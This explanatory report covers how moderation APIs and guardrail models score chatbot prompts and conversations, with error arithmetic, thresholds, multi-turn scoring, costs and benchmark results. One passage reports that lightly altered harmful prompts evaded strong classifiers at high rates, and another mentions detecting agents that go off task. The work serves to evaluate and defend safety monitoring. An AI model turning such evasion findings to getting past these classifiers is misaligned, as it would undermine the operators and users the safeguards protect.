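# Automated Risk Scoring of Prompts and Conversations in High-Risk AI Systems

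## How software assigns a risk score to a prompt or a conversation

Many companies that offer a chatbot also run a risk classifier, software that labels or scores text for potential harm. Some companies build their own, while others send each message to a moderation API, a classifier run by an outside company. Newer classifiers are often guardrail models, which are language models trained to judge another model's prompts and replies. Nearly all classifiers compute a risk score at some stage, a number that should rise with the likelihood or severity of harm.

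The simplest use of a risk score is screening a single message. Operators increasingly also want a score for a whole conversation, or session, that changes with every turn (one user message and its reply). Both are harder than they look, and much of the difficulty is arithmetic.

### One message, from keyboard to action

If a patient whose appointment has been cancelled for the third time tells a clinic's booking assistant that the clinic should burn its calendar down and start again, the operator's software might send that sentence to a classifier such as OpenAI's free moderation API. According to the API's documentation, *Moderation*, the reply contains 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, along with narrower versions of each. It also contains a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag.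 In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, used the same service for measurement and point out that the API does not disclose its threshold, the score above which the system acts, so the operator cannot find it out. They also needed one score where the service gives 13, and took the highest. That is a sensible default, but it ranks a 0.9 for harassment above a 0.4 for suicidal intent. An operator who cares more about suicidal intent can ignore the vendor's flags and set a threshold for each category.

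Operators who use a vendor's risk scores should know what the scores measure. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that the text contains a given kind of content, so a mild insult can score very high. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a comparable service, and AWS's *Concepts* describes a severity score for hateful or violent content but a confidence score for personal data. A 0.7 from one vendor may therefore not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from another. The meaning of one vendor's scores can also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration, so a safeguard can change even if the operator changes nothing.

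Guardrail models are language models, which write words, so getting a score from them takes an extra step. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local languages and contexts, explains that many of these models output only a label at a fixed threshold. To get a score, researchers stop the model at the point where it must write "Safe" or "Unsafe" and read the probability of each word. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is easier but, on the evidence below, works much worse.

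The next step is to act on the score. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* says that the service only detects; the operator's own code determines whether to block the message, let it pass, retry or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI calls its scores signals for the operator's policy (the written definition of what counts as harmful) and advises against treating them as an automatic block. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler option, which is to add instructions to the model's prompt in real time to steer the reply when a classifier suspects spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether, and for patterns of violations it may warn the user or close the account.

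The patient with the cancelled appointments has a fair chance of being referred to a reviewer. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a compact guardrail model, lists "burn it down" among the harmless figurative phrases that its model flagged. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal may also trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it is declining to help with.

Two gaps in this process are easy to overlook. First, a moderation call can fail. OpenAI's service then returns an error instead of scores, and the operator needs a rule for whether to let everything through unscreened or shut the assistant down for everybody. Second, the classifier may not receive everything the model receives. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when an assistant looks things up with outside tools, the guardrail attached to the call does not evaluate the results.

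### Three things called risk

People who work on these systems use the word "risk" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A risk score can measure the harm in a piece of text or the danger a person may be in. A novelist who asks for a murder scene may score high for violence without anyone being in danger. Someone who mentions having given away the dog and settled every debt might score near zero in all 13 of OpenAI's content categories and still be the user who most needs attention. The distinction also affects what action to take, because blocking a message does not help a person in trouble. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a response to the second kind of risk. An adult can nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. OpenAI's content categories mix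 the two kinds of risk, since "violence" covers anything that depicts injury, whereas "self-harm/intent" concerns what the speaker means to do.

The last sense comes from EU law, under which an AI system is high-risk if its intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, brings strict duties. This classification applies to the system, not to individual messages. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk from the start, even if it only processes innocuous CVs.

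### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases in a reviewer's queue that are truly harmful. It depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are in the traffic.

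Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% scores one million sessions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

- Harmful sessions: 1,000, of which it flags 900.
- Harmless sessions: 999,000, of which it flags 9,990.
- Precision: 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%.

Eleven of every twelve flags are false. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, clearing the queue takes about 900 hours, and 100 harmful sessions are still missed because they were never flagged. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

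Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag adds a helpline number to the reply, 9,990 people see a line they did not need. If it closes an account or sends someone to a user's door, using the classifier is indefensible unless a person checks each case first.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is a round number, but low rates are normal in general-purpose chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions with the "much rarer cases" that call for caution. Published tests tend to have higher base rates, which raises precision. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go off task, calculates precision from the base rate, a step many papers skip. Its best detector has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, and since 8.1% of the test cases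 are harmful, its precision is about 60%. The paper calls that base rate realistic, which may be true for the agents in question. At 1 in 1,000, the same detector would have a precision of under 2%.

Researchers often fold precision and recall into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging only a handful of obvious cases. *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark for guardrail models, gives that as the reason to read precision together with recall. But F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. The classifier in the worked example has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, and the same classifier's F1 falls to 0.15 on the million sessions.

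### A good ranking is not a threshold

The other popular summary is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores above a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Because it covers every threshold, it doesn't show how well a classifier performs at any particular one. Halving every score a classifier produces leaves its AUROC unchanged, but an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

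Recalibration can correct miscalibrated scores, but it doesn't change how a classifier ranks cases, and two classifiers with the same AUROC can rank them very differently. For example, classifier A scores 80% of harmful cases above every harmless case and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmless ones. Classifier B scores 80% of harmless cases below every harmful case and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmful ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 80% of harmful cases and B catches 5%. At a false positive rate of 20%, A catches 84% and B catches all of them.

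This happens with real systems. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, compared guardrail models that reason step by step before giving a verdict with the same models answering immediately. Reasoning raised accuracy and generally raised AUROC. But when the threshold was set for a false positive rate of at most 1%, one model trained on safety data had an average recall of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. At its default threshold, the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9% but a false positive rate of 15.3%, which would mean about 153,000 false flags in the million sessions above.

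Reasoning can make a model overconfident in its verdict. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Wrong verdicts got the same extreme scores as right ones, so no threshold could separate them. Asking models to state their own confidence worked even less well. For one open model answering without reasoning, recall at the 1% limit averaged 10.0% with stated confidence, compared with 30.6% when the researchers took the score from word probabilities.

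Someone has to choose a threshold, and there are several ways to do it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) computes two thresholds from the same scores. One maximises recall minus the false positive rate, known as the Youden index. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them. Neither suits the million sessions very well, because only 1,000 of them are harmful. The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positives, but a point of recall catches 10 more harmful sessions, while a point of false positives adds 9,990 false flags. The no-miss threshold depends on a single unusual example, and its guarantee covers only harmful cases that people have already found.

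A more practical way to set the threshold is to cap the false positive rate and accept whatever recall results. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, did this for a model that detects unsafe conversations and marks the turns responsible. They capped the rate at 5% on one batch of conversations, but it rose to 8.6% on fresh conversations of the same kind and to 20.4% on 587 harmless conversations that they had built to look suspicious. The last set was a deliberately hard test, but conversations at a clinic or crisis service, where ordinary users discuss overdoses and injuries all day, might well resemble it more than they resemble general chat. The false positive rate therefore depends on the users as well as on the classifier and threshold.

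A measured false-positive rate also depends on the benchmark's labels. After reviewing their model's false positives, the *GLiGuard* researchers judged that the benchmark had arguably mislabelled a notable portion of them as safe. They conclude that the true rate is lower than the measured one. This conclusion favours their model, but it is plausible because people disagree about where harm begins.

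### Twenty chances to be wrong

The numbers so far treat a session as one decision. Many systems instead score each turn separately and flag the session if any turn crosses the threshold, which gives the classifier a fresh chance of error at every turn. If the false positive rate is 1% per turn and errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-turn sessions with at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

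At that rate, about 182,000 harmless sessions in the earlier example would raise an alarm. Even if the system still caught 900 of the harmful ones, precision would fall to about 0.5%. Bringing the session-level false-alarm rate back to 1% would require a per-turn rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 harmless turns.

The formula assumes that errors on different turns are independent, which is doubtful. A nurse who asks about dosages in one turn will probably ask about them in the next, and a classifier that misjudges the first question will tend to misjudge the second. Errors therefore concentrate in fewer sessions. On harmless but suspicious-looking conversations, Subramanian and colleagues' model wrongly marked 19.8% of user turns as evidence of an unsafe conversation, and 42.2% of the conversations had at least one such mark. The conversation-level rate was about double the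 turn-level rate, but well below the roughly 75% that independence would predict at about 6.3 user turns per conversation. The 18% figure is therefore best taken as a warning about the size of the effect. Clustering also means that the same nurse gets false alarms repeatedly.

### How much of the conversation to score

Scoring turns one at a time has a second defect that a more accurate classifier would not fix. A user might write "Can I double it?" after discussing a pancake recipe for four when eight guests are coming, or after discussing a toddler's dose of fever medicine. A classifier that receives only that message must give it the same score in both conversations, so at least one score will be wrong.

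Stateless scoring rates each turn on its own, while stateful scoring also uses information from earlier turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines the gap between them. Let g be a score that depends only on the current turn and G a score that also depends on the turns before it. The gap consists of sessions that, taken as a whole, violate the policy, and in which g stays below its threshold at every turn but G crosses its own threshold at some point. This definition slightly favors stateful scoring because it leaves out harm that no history-aware score can detect. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik write that most safety mechanisms still work turn by turn.

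There are five common ways to decide what the classifier receives.

The cheapest method is to send only the latest turn for scoring. AWS's guardrail checks the full conversation by default, but a developer can mark the newest message as the only part to assess. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting for this, which is recommended for speed and cost. Sometimes nobody chooses this method. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue filed for the website-building software Drupal, reports that two guardrail plugins received the full chat history but checked only its final message. Sending only the latest message also has a privacy advantage, because an outside vendor receives no more than one message at a time.

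With a sliding window, the software sends only the last few turns, say five, to be scored. This would work in the toddler's medicine example if the dose came up two turns ago, but fail if the parent had spent the last ten minutes asking about something else. The compute needed per turn stops growing once the window is full.

Sending the whole transcript loses nothing, and it is the most expensive option because the classifier processes the early turns again at every later one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists content filters in Europe at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. If each turn adds 1,000 characters and the operator scores the session after every turn, a million 20-turn sessions cost roughly this much:

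| Text scored at each turn | Units per session | Price per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest turn | 20 | €5,200 |
| Last five turns | 90 | €23,300 |
| Whole transcript | 210 | €54,300 |

Scoring the whole transcript costs ten times as much as scoring only the latest turn, and the ratio grows with the length of the session. These sums are small next to the bill for 900 hours of human review. Delay may matter more than money. In a sample log in AWS's documentation, the guardrail took 240 of the call's 721 milliseconds on a very short message. An operator can hide the delay by showing the reply while the check continues in the background, but the user may then have read a harmful reply before the check finishes. OpenAI returns scores for a generated reply only once the full text exists. Sending the whole transcript each time also weakens privacy, because a diagnosis that a patient mentions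 in the second turn goes to the vendor again with each of the next eighteen turns.

The fourth way is to carry forward a state, which is a compact record of the session such as a list of numbers or a few running scores. The software updates the state after each turn and combines it with the next turn alone to produce a score. The computation per turn stays the same however long the session runs, and the system doesn't need to keep the earlier text. But it loses any information the state didn't capture. If the state tracked the topic of the conversation but not the child's age, "Can I double it?" is ambiguous again, and the age can't be recovered if the earlier text was discarded.

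The last way of scoring uses information from earlier sessions. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that ChatGPT may use safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model writes them in rare high-risk situations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses each account's summaries together to find activity that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Scoring across sessions takes little extra computing if few accounts need it. However, an error in a note can affect the score of every later conversation that draws on it, and the user probably does not know the note exists.

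Using history across sessions also requires someone to keep the text, or something derived from it, and business customers often have contracts that forbid this. Under zero data retention, the AI company deletes prompts and replies once it has processed them. OpenAI's existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually under this arrangement, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic instead instituted a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's proposed compromise, Private Safety Processing, leaves the text on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions,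 and OpenAI staff receive the type and severity of an alert but not the text that triggered it.

OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, so a false positive can lead to a reviewer reading a harmless conversation.

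## Moderation APIs tested in specialised fields

The calculations so far assume a classifier that catches 90% of harmful cases. The moderation APIs that many companies rely on catch far fewer on questions about finance, medicine and law, and in two published tests some of them caught almost none. The rates are low partly because of which harms the vendors chose to cover, and partly because of how researchers build and reuse their tests.

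### Some vendors return a score, others a verdict

OpenAI's moderation API returns both scores and flags. The scores are more useful because an operator who finds the flags too lenient can set a stricter threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias, who were trying to make chatbot replies safer, stopped adjusting a reply once its highest score fell below 0.1, on the grounds that developers had found scores above that level worth acting on.

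Other services return only a decision. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. They write that these two services expose no explicit score or confidence value. Without scores, they could not calculate AUPRC, which is related to AUROC and measures the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. They instead reported recall, false positive rate and F1 at the threshold each vendor had chosen. Whether scores are available may depend on which service an operator calls, since AWS also documents a check that returns severity scores.

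Suppose a moderation service returns verdicts without scores, catches half of all harmful prompts and flags 12% of harmless ones, but the operator can review only 1%. With scores, the operator could quickly work out how many harmful prompts the service would still catch at that limit. Without them, the operator depends on whatever strictness settings the vendor offers. FlexGuard, a guardrail model, is designed to remove this limitation by producing one score meant to work for several standards of strictness.

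### A test written in professional jargon

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, built a test of 2,275 items, of which 964 cover finance, 771 medicine and 540 law. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, wanted harmful requests that a layperson could mistake for ordinary professional ones. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so obscuring it would misrepresent what the asset is worth.

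The researchers found such terms by crawling Wikipedia, removing the names of people, places and companies, and having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, pick out the terms that could appear in a harmful request. Three annotators voted on the remaining terms, which left 2,646. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, with instructions to use technical vocabulary instead of obviously harmful words. It also wrote harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles in the same fields.

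Three other language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) assigned each prompt to one of 13 harm categories or labelled it "unharmful". The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of these models chose the same label and it matched the label GPT-4o's prompt was intended to have.

Human experts checked only the finance items. The three reviewers, all bank employees and co-authors of the paper, agreed almost perfectly with the models. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the reviewers saw the models' label beside each prompt before choosing their own, which tends to pull people towards it. Choi and colleagues also treat the finance result as grounds for trusting the medical and legal labels, which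 no doctor or lawyer checked. However, the models agreed with each other much less often on medicine. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance prompts generated for the project, but for only 50% of the medical ones.

Some labels are debatable. One prompt presented as an example of harm asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome of an event with different bookmakers. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, yet the bank employees had instructions to mark a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought help with breaking the law.

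The results are still hard to attribute to noise. OpenAI's API had an F1 of 0.5% on prompts and 0.6% on replies, and its best result in any single field was 2.0%, on medical replies. An F1 of 0.5% corresponds to catching about one in 400 harmful prompts. On finance prompts the API's F1 was 0.0%, which on a test this small means that it missed every harmful prompt. Azure scored 14.1% on prompts and 2.6% on replies. WildGuard, a free, downloadable guardrail model, scored 84.4% on prompts and 77.4% on replies.

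The team's own guardrail model had the highest F1 on prompts, at 93.3%, but this overstates its lead because the researchers trained it on prompts made by the same process as the test set. When they left those prompts out of the training data, its F1 fell to 85.3%, about level with WildGuard. The gap between WildGuard and the commercial APIs isn't inflated in this way, since neither had that advantage.

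### The same services in seven more fields

Kang and colleagues built their test from written rules instead of vocabulary. They gathered more than 150 policy documents, including company codes of conduct, guidance from bar associations and an oversight report from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Language models extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents, and other models wrote prompts that broke each rule. They then edited each harmful prompt as lightly as possible to produce a harmless counterpart. A request for help committing an offence might become a request for help spotting one. The harmless prompts are unusually hard to classify because each shares most of its words with a harmful one.

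The test covers eight areas, none of them medicine. For seven of these, the table gives recall, in per cent, for OpenAI's older text-only model, its newer model, the services from Microsoft and Amazon, and WildGuard for comparison.

| Field | OpenAI, older | OpenAI, newer | Azure | Bedrock | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 |
| Law | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 33.1 | 63.8 |
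| Education | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 43.9 | 65.2 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 1.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 43.3 | 72.3 |
| Writing code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 37.4 | 50.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.4 | 46.9 | 1.8 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Social media (messaging) | 7.1 | 14.7 | 12.7 | 27.9 | 85.1 |

Of the four commercial services, Bedrock caught the most harmful requests in every field, but it also raised many false alarms. Across the five policy documents behind the finance prompts, it flagged between 9% and 15% of harmless requests. OpenAI's newer model flagged at most 0.3%. Azure flagged none, but it also caught none of the harmful requests.

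On the million sessions from the earlier example, of which 1,000 are harmful, Bedrock's recall of 53% and false positive rate of 12% would yield 530 correct flags and about 120,000 false ones. OpenAI's newer model, with a recall of 9.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would yield 91 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Neither is much use as the only safeguard. Bedrock would raise fewer false flags on real traffic, because few customers phrase innocent questions as near-copies of criminal ones.

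F1 is a poor guide for choosing between moderation models. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, caught 44.6% of harmful finance prompts and flagged between 43% and 48% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. Its F1 was still 46.9%, against 16.6% for OpenAI's newer model, because half of the test prompts are harmful and F1 on such a test favours models that flag many prompts. Flagging half of the prompts at random would give an F1 of about 50%.

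Adding context also changes the results, sometimes for the worse. When Kang and colleagues attached a chatbot's reply to each finance request, Bedrock's false positive rate fell from 9–16% to 3–6%, and its recall held steady or rose slightly. But the recall of one version of Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail model, dropped from 75–88% to 7–15%, perhaps because it was judging the reply instead of the request. Kang and colleagues list better performance on conversations among their general findings, but they compared only code and cybersecurity. Operators should therefore test a classifier on text in the exact form it will receive.

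None of these figures accounts for users who try to evade the classifier. Kang and colleagues took harmful prompts that five of the strongest classifiers had all caught, altered them, and measured how many then got through. The share ranged from about a fifth for WildGuard to over nine-tenths for another Granite Guardian model. The comparison didn't include the commercial moderation services, for which attacks that build up over several turns are a separate problem.

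### What a score of zero means

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it offers the scores only as signals for the operator's own policy, and its categories centre on abuse, sex, violence, self-harm and illicit acts. Choi and colleagues count "Unqualified Professional Advice" and misinformation as harms, but OpenAI has no category for either. Its free service is therefore the wrong tool for catching negligent investment advice.

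The evidence largely supports that defence. One of the public test sets that Choi and colleagues used is OpenAI's own, published in 2023 with labels in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. On that set, OpenAI's API scored 79.0%, ahead of the specialised model's 77.3%, and Azure's 80.6% was the best of all 12 classifiers. On HarmBench, which consists entirely of harmful requests, OpenAI's F1 was 9.6%, which corresponds to catching 12 of the 239 requests. But HarmBench includes prompts about copyright, which none of OpenAI's categories cover.

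Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern for Instagram's rules, using one method in one test. OpenAI's newer model had an F1 of 58% for hate speech, 16% for misinformation and 4% for abuse of the platform itself. The lack of a matching category explains most of that drop. But WildGuard reached 85% on hate speech, which OpenAI's policy clearly covers, so the API is also a weaker classifier within its own policy.

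The API's poor result on finance fraud is harder to defend, because OpenAI does have a category for illicit acts. The finance test includes a request for help in falsifying import declarations to reduce the duty, which looks clearly illicit. Choi and colleagues may have tested an older model, however. They cite the API by its 2023 publication, and the eight categories in OpenAI's test set from that year include nothing on crime. Their recall of zero for finance also matches what Kang and colleagues found for OpenAI's older model, whereas the newer one caught 9.1%. If Choi and colleagues did test the older model, part of the headline result is out of date. A recall of 9.1% is still very low for a model with a suitable category, and the same model's 46.9% on cybersecurity suggests that it recognises some kinds of crime far better than others.

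A badly placed threshold can also produce a score near zero. ShieldGemma, a guardrail model from Google, caught 10.4% of Choi and colleagues' harmful prompts at its default threshold, with almost no false positives. When they set the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts were flagged, recall rose to 54.8% overall and from 1.0% to 62.3% in finance. The model ranked the prompts fairly well, but its default threshold was too high to catch most of the harmful ones. OpenAI's scores would allow the same check, but Choi and colleagues' tables of recall at a fixed false positive rate leave out the commercial APIs. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published F1 whether a lower threshold would make the service effective in these fields.

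These explanations lead to different remedies. If the vendor has no category for the harm, changing the threshold won't help, and the operator needs another classifier, perhaps a general-purpose model with a written policy. GPT-4o, used this way, caught 75.6% of Kang and colleagues' harmful finance prompts with almost no false positives. That figure probably overstates its ability, since another OpenAI model wrote the prompts. But *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on five public test sets, where GPT-4o averaged 77.2% and OpenAI's moderation API 34.9%. The free moderation API remains attractive because a general-purpose model costs more per message and takes longer to answer.

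### Five test sets that everyone uses

Two of these three papers propose a new guardrail model, and it is common for such papers to prove the model's worth on the same few public sets. Choi and colleagues used eight besides their own. Wang and colleagues used a similar group, as did *GLiGuard* and Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, who detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. Five sets, or versions of them, appear in all four papers:

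- OpenAI's moderation set
- HarmBench
- Aegis, from the chip company Nvidia
- the test set that accompanies WildGuard
- XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous

Reusing a common test makes results comparable, but it also has drawbacks. *GLiGuard* trained its model on WildGuard's training data and then tested it on WildGuard's test set, as did Mohammad and Bayazıt, which gives both models one easy test. Choi and colleagues found that 18.6% of their dataset consisted of near-duplicates of prompts in BeaverTails, another of their eight public sets. They attribute the overlap to a shared source.

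Some papers also appear to reuse old scores. Wang and colleagues' F1 scores for OpenAI's API exactly match those of Choi and colleagues on four prompt sets (25.4%, 79.0%, 9.6% and 12.1%). Two independent runs could agree like that if the API had not changed between them, but it is more likely that at least one team copied figures from earlier work. On one set of replies, where the two papers should also agree, they report 37.1% and 16.9%. Readers therefore can't assume that an API score in a 2026 table comes from a 2026 run.

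The more serious weakness is that the benchmarks contain too few harmless prompts. HarmBench's prompt set has none, so a classifier that flagged every message would score 100% on it. XSTest has 250, and a classifier that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 1%. That is more than ten times the rate at which half the flags in the earlier example would be correct.

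A larger test set would not help if its harmless prompts were easy to classify. For example, a vendor might test its classifier on 100,000 school mathematics problems and find that it flags 0.1% of them. Such problems rarely contain words that appear in harmful requests, so they cause few false positives. The same classifier might flag 20% of harmless messages about overdoses, debt or violent partners, and 0.1% of other harmless messages. In a general assistant where 2% of harmless messages are about those subjects, its overall false positive rate would be about 0.5%. At a crisis service where half of them are, the rate would be about 10%, but the mathematics test would give 0.1% for both services.

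Published false positive rates vary just as much. WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 41.2% of those in Aegis, though some of the Aegis figure probably reflects different ideas of what counts as harmful. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.6% of Choi and colleagues' harmless finance prompts, which came from Wikipedia articles, and between 40% and 59% of Kang and colleagues' lightly edited counterparts. WildGuard, however, did slightly better on the edited prompts than on the Wikipedia ones. Neither set is therefore harder for both models, and a false positive rate measured on somebody else's harmless prompts is a weak predictor of the rate on an operator's own.

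### When the classifier belongs to someone else

An operator that uses a commercial API depends on the provider's updates. OpenAI has said that it will keep upgrading its model, and the two OpenAI columns in the table above show that recall on cybersecurity rose from 0.4% to 46.9% with the new version. That is an improvement, but a security firm whose staff routinely discuss attacks might suddenly find its review queue full without having changed its own code.

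Upgrades can also make moderation worse. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has a higher average F1 on Instagram's rules than Llama Guard 3 but does slightly worse on hate speech. On prompts that Kang and colleagues derived from the EU's AI Act, its recall was 3.8%, down from 38.7% for Llama Guard 3. Operators can keep running Llama Guard 3 because Meta released it for download. API customers can keep an old version only if the vendor offers dated versions, and only until the vendor retires them. Operators can protect themselves by scoring a fixed set of their own messages every night and checking whether the scores shift.

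When a moderation API goes down, the operator has to either let messages through unchecked or refuse everyone. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. That much unchecked time is tolerable for a shopping assistant, but both choices are bad for a clinic's triage assistant, since one removes the safeguard and the other turns away patients. A small classifier on the operator's own servers can take over during an outage, even if it is less accurate. *GLiGuard*, at 0.3 billion parameters, is small enough to be used this way.

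Privacy is the hardest of the three to fix by engineering. Banks, hospitals and law firms owe their clients confidentiality, and a moderation call sends the client's words to another company. Removing names first helps, but other details, such as a child's age in a question about dosage, may be needed to recognise that a message is dangerous. In finance and law, operators can also disclose sensitive text for little protection, since the services from OpenAI and Microsoft missed over 90% of the harmful requests in Kang and colleagues' test.

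Running an open model in-house avoids all of this, and the hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Every downloadable model in Kang and colleagues' comparison fits on a single workstation graphics card. Choi and colleagues trained their model in about three hours on four data-centre processors, and a version with only 1.5 billion parameters still reached an F1 of 89.6% on their expert prompts. But their data is entirely in English, and they warn that it will need regular updates as harmful requests change. The vendor of a commercial API does that work for its customers, whereas the operator of an in-house model has to do it, and a hospital or law firm may have nobody on staff who can.

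## FlexGuard: one score for several standards of strictness

An operator that runs its own guardrail model also has to make it follow the operator's policy. A dating site and a homework helper may receive the same flirtatious message, and only the homework helper should block it. Most guardrail models answer "safe" or "unsafe" according to the policy behind their training labels, so a model that suits one of these operators will be wrong for the other. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a single score instead. The team, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained a model to rate how harmful a text is from 0 to 100 and let each operator choose the threshold.

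### How the model learns to score

FlexGuard takes a prompt or a reply, writes out some reasoning, and returns a harm category and a score. The seven categories are violence, illegal behaviour, sexual content, privacy, discrimination and harassment, misinformation, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A score of 0–20 is negligible, 21–40 low, 41–60 moderate, 61–80 high and 81–100 extreme.

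Public training sets mostly label texts only as safe or unsafe, so Ding and colleagues used a larger language model to produce the scores. They compared three candidates with human annotators on 1,000 texts. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with the humans on 69.9% of prompts, against 51.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Doubao then scored the training data of WildGuard and Aegis using a written rubric. The rubric gives each band a base score of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, adds points for factors such as clear intent and the share of the text that concerns the harm, and subtracts points for vague wording.

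Some of these scores contradicted the original labels, so the team rescaled them. A text with the label "safe" had its score squeezed into the range 0–40, and an "unsafe" one into 40–100:

- safe: new score = 0.4 × old score
- unsafe: new score = 40 + 0.6 × old score

Oddly, this rescaling moves a text that Doubao scored at 50, the middle of the moderate band, to 20 or 70. The new moderate band contains only texts that Doubao scored at 33 or below and that were labeled "unsafe". Agreement with the human annotators still rose slightly, to 72.1% on prompts, so the team may in practice have rescaled only the conflicting scores.

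In training, a general model with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate Doubao's reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right category and for getting close to the target score, with the score reward falling in proportion to the error. Without the score reward, average F1 on prompts was 69.7%, compared with 81.8% for the full method.

The operator then sets a threshold, with presets of 20 for a strict standard, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, and FlexGuard flags anything that scores at or above it. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1. Ding and colleagues ran the model with some randomness, averaging three runs, so a message close to the threshold might pass on one run and be flagged on the next.

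### What happens when strictness changes

The team's test, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies, and human annotators checked each one's band. Half are negligible, and the other four bands have an eighth each. The strict standard counts everything above negligible as unsafe, the moderate standard everything above low, and the loose standard only high and extreme. The table gives F1 on prompts, in per cent. The last row is a calculation added for comparison.

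| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, preset thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from Alibaba, fell by 16 points (19.2%) between the strict and loose standards, even with a separate threshold tuned for each. FlexGuard fell by 6.8%.

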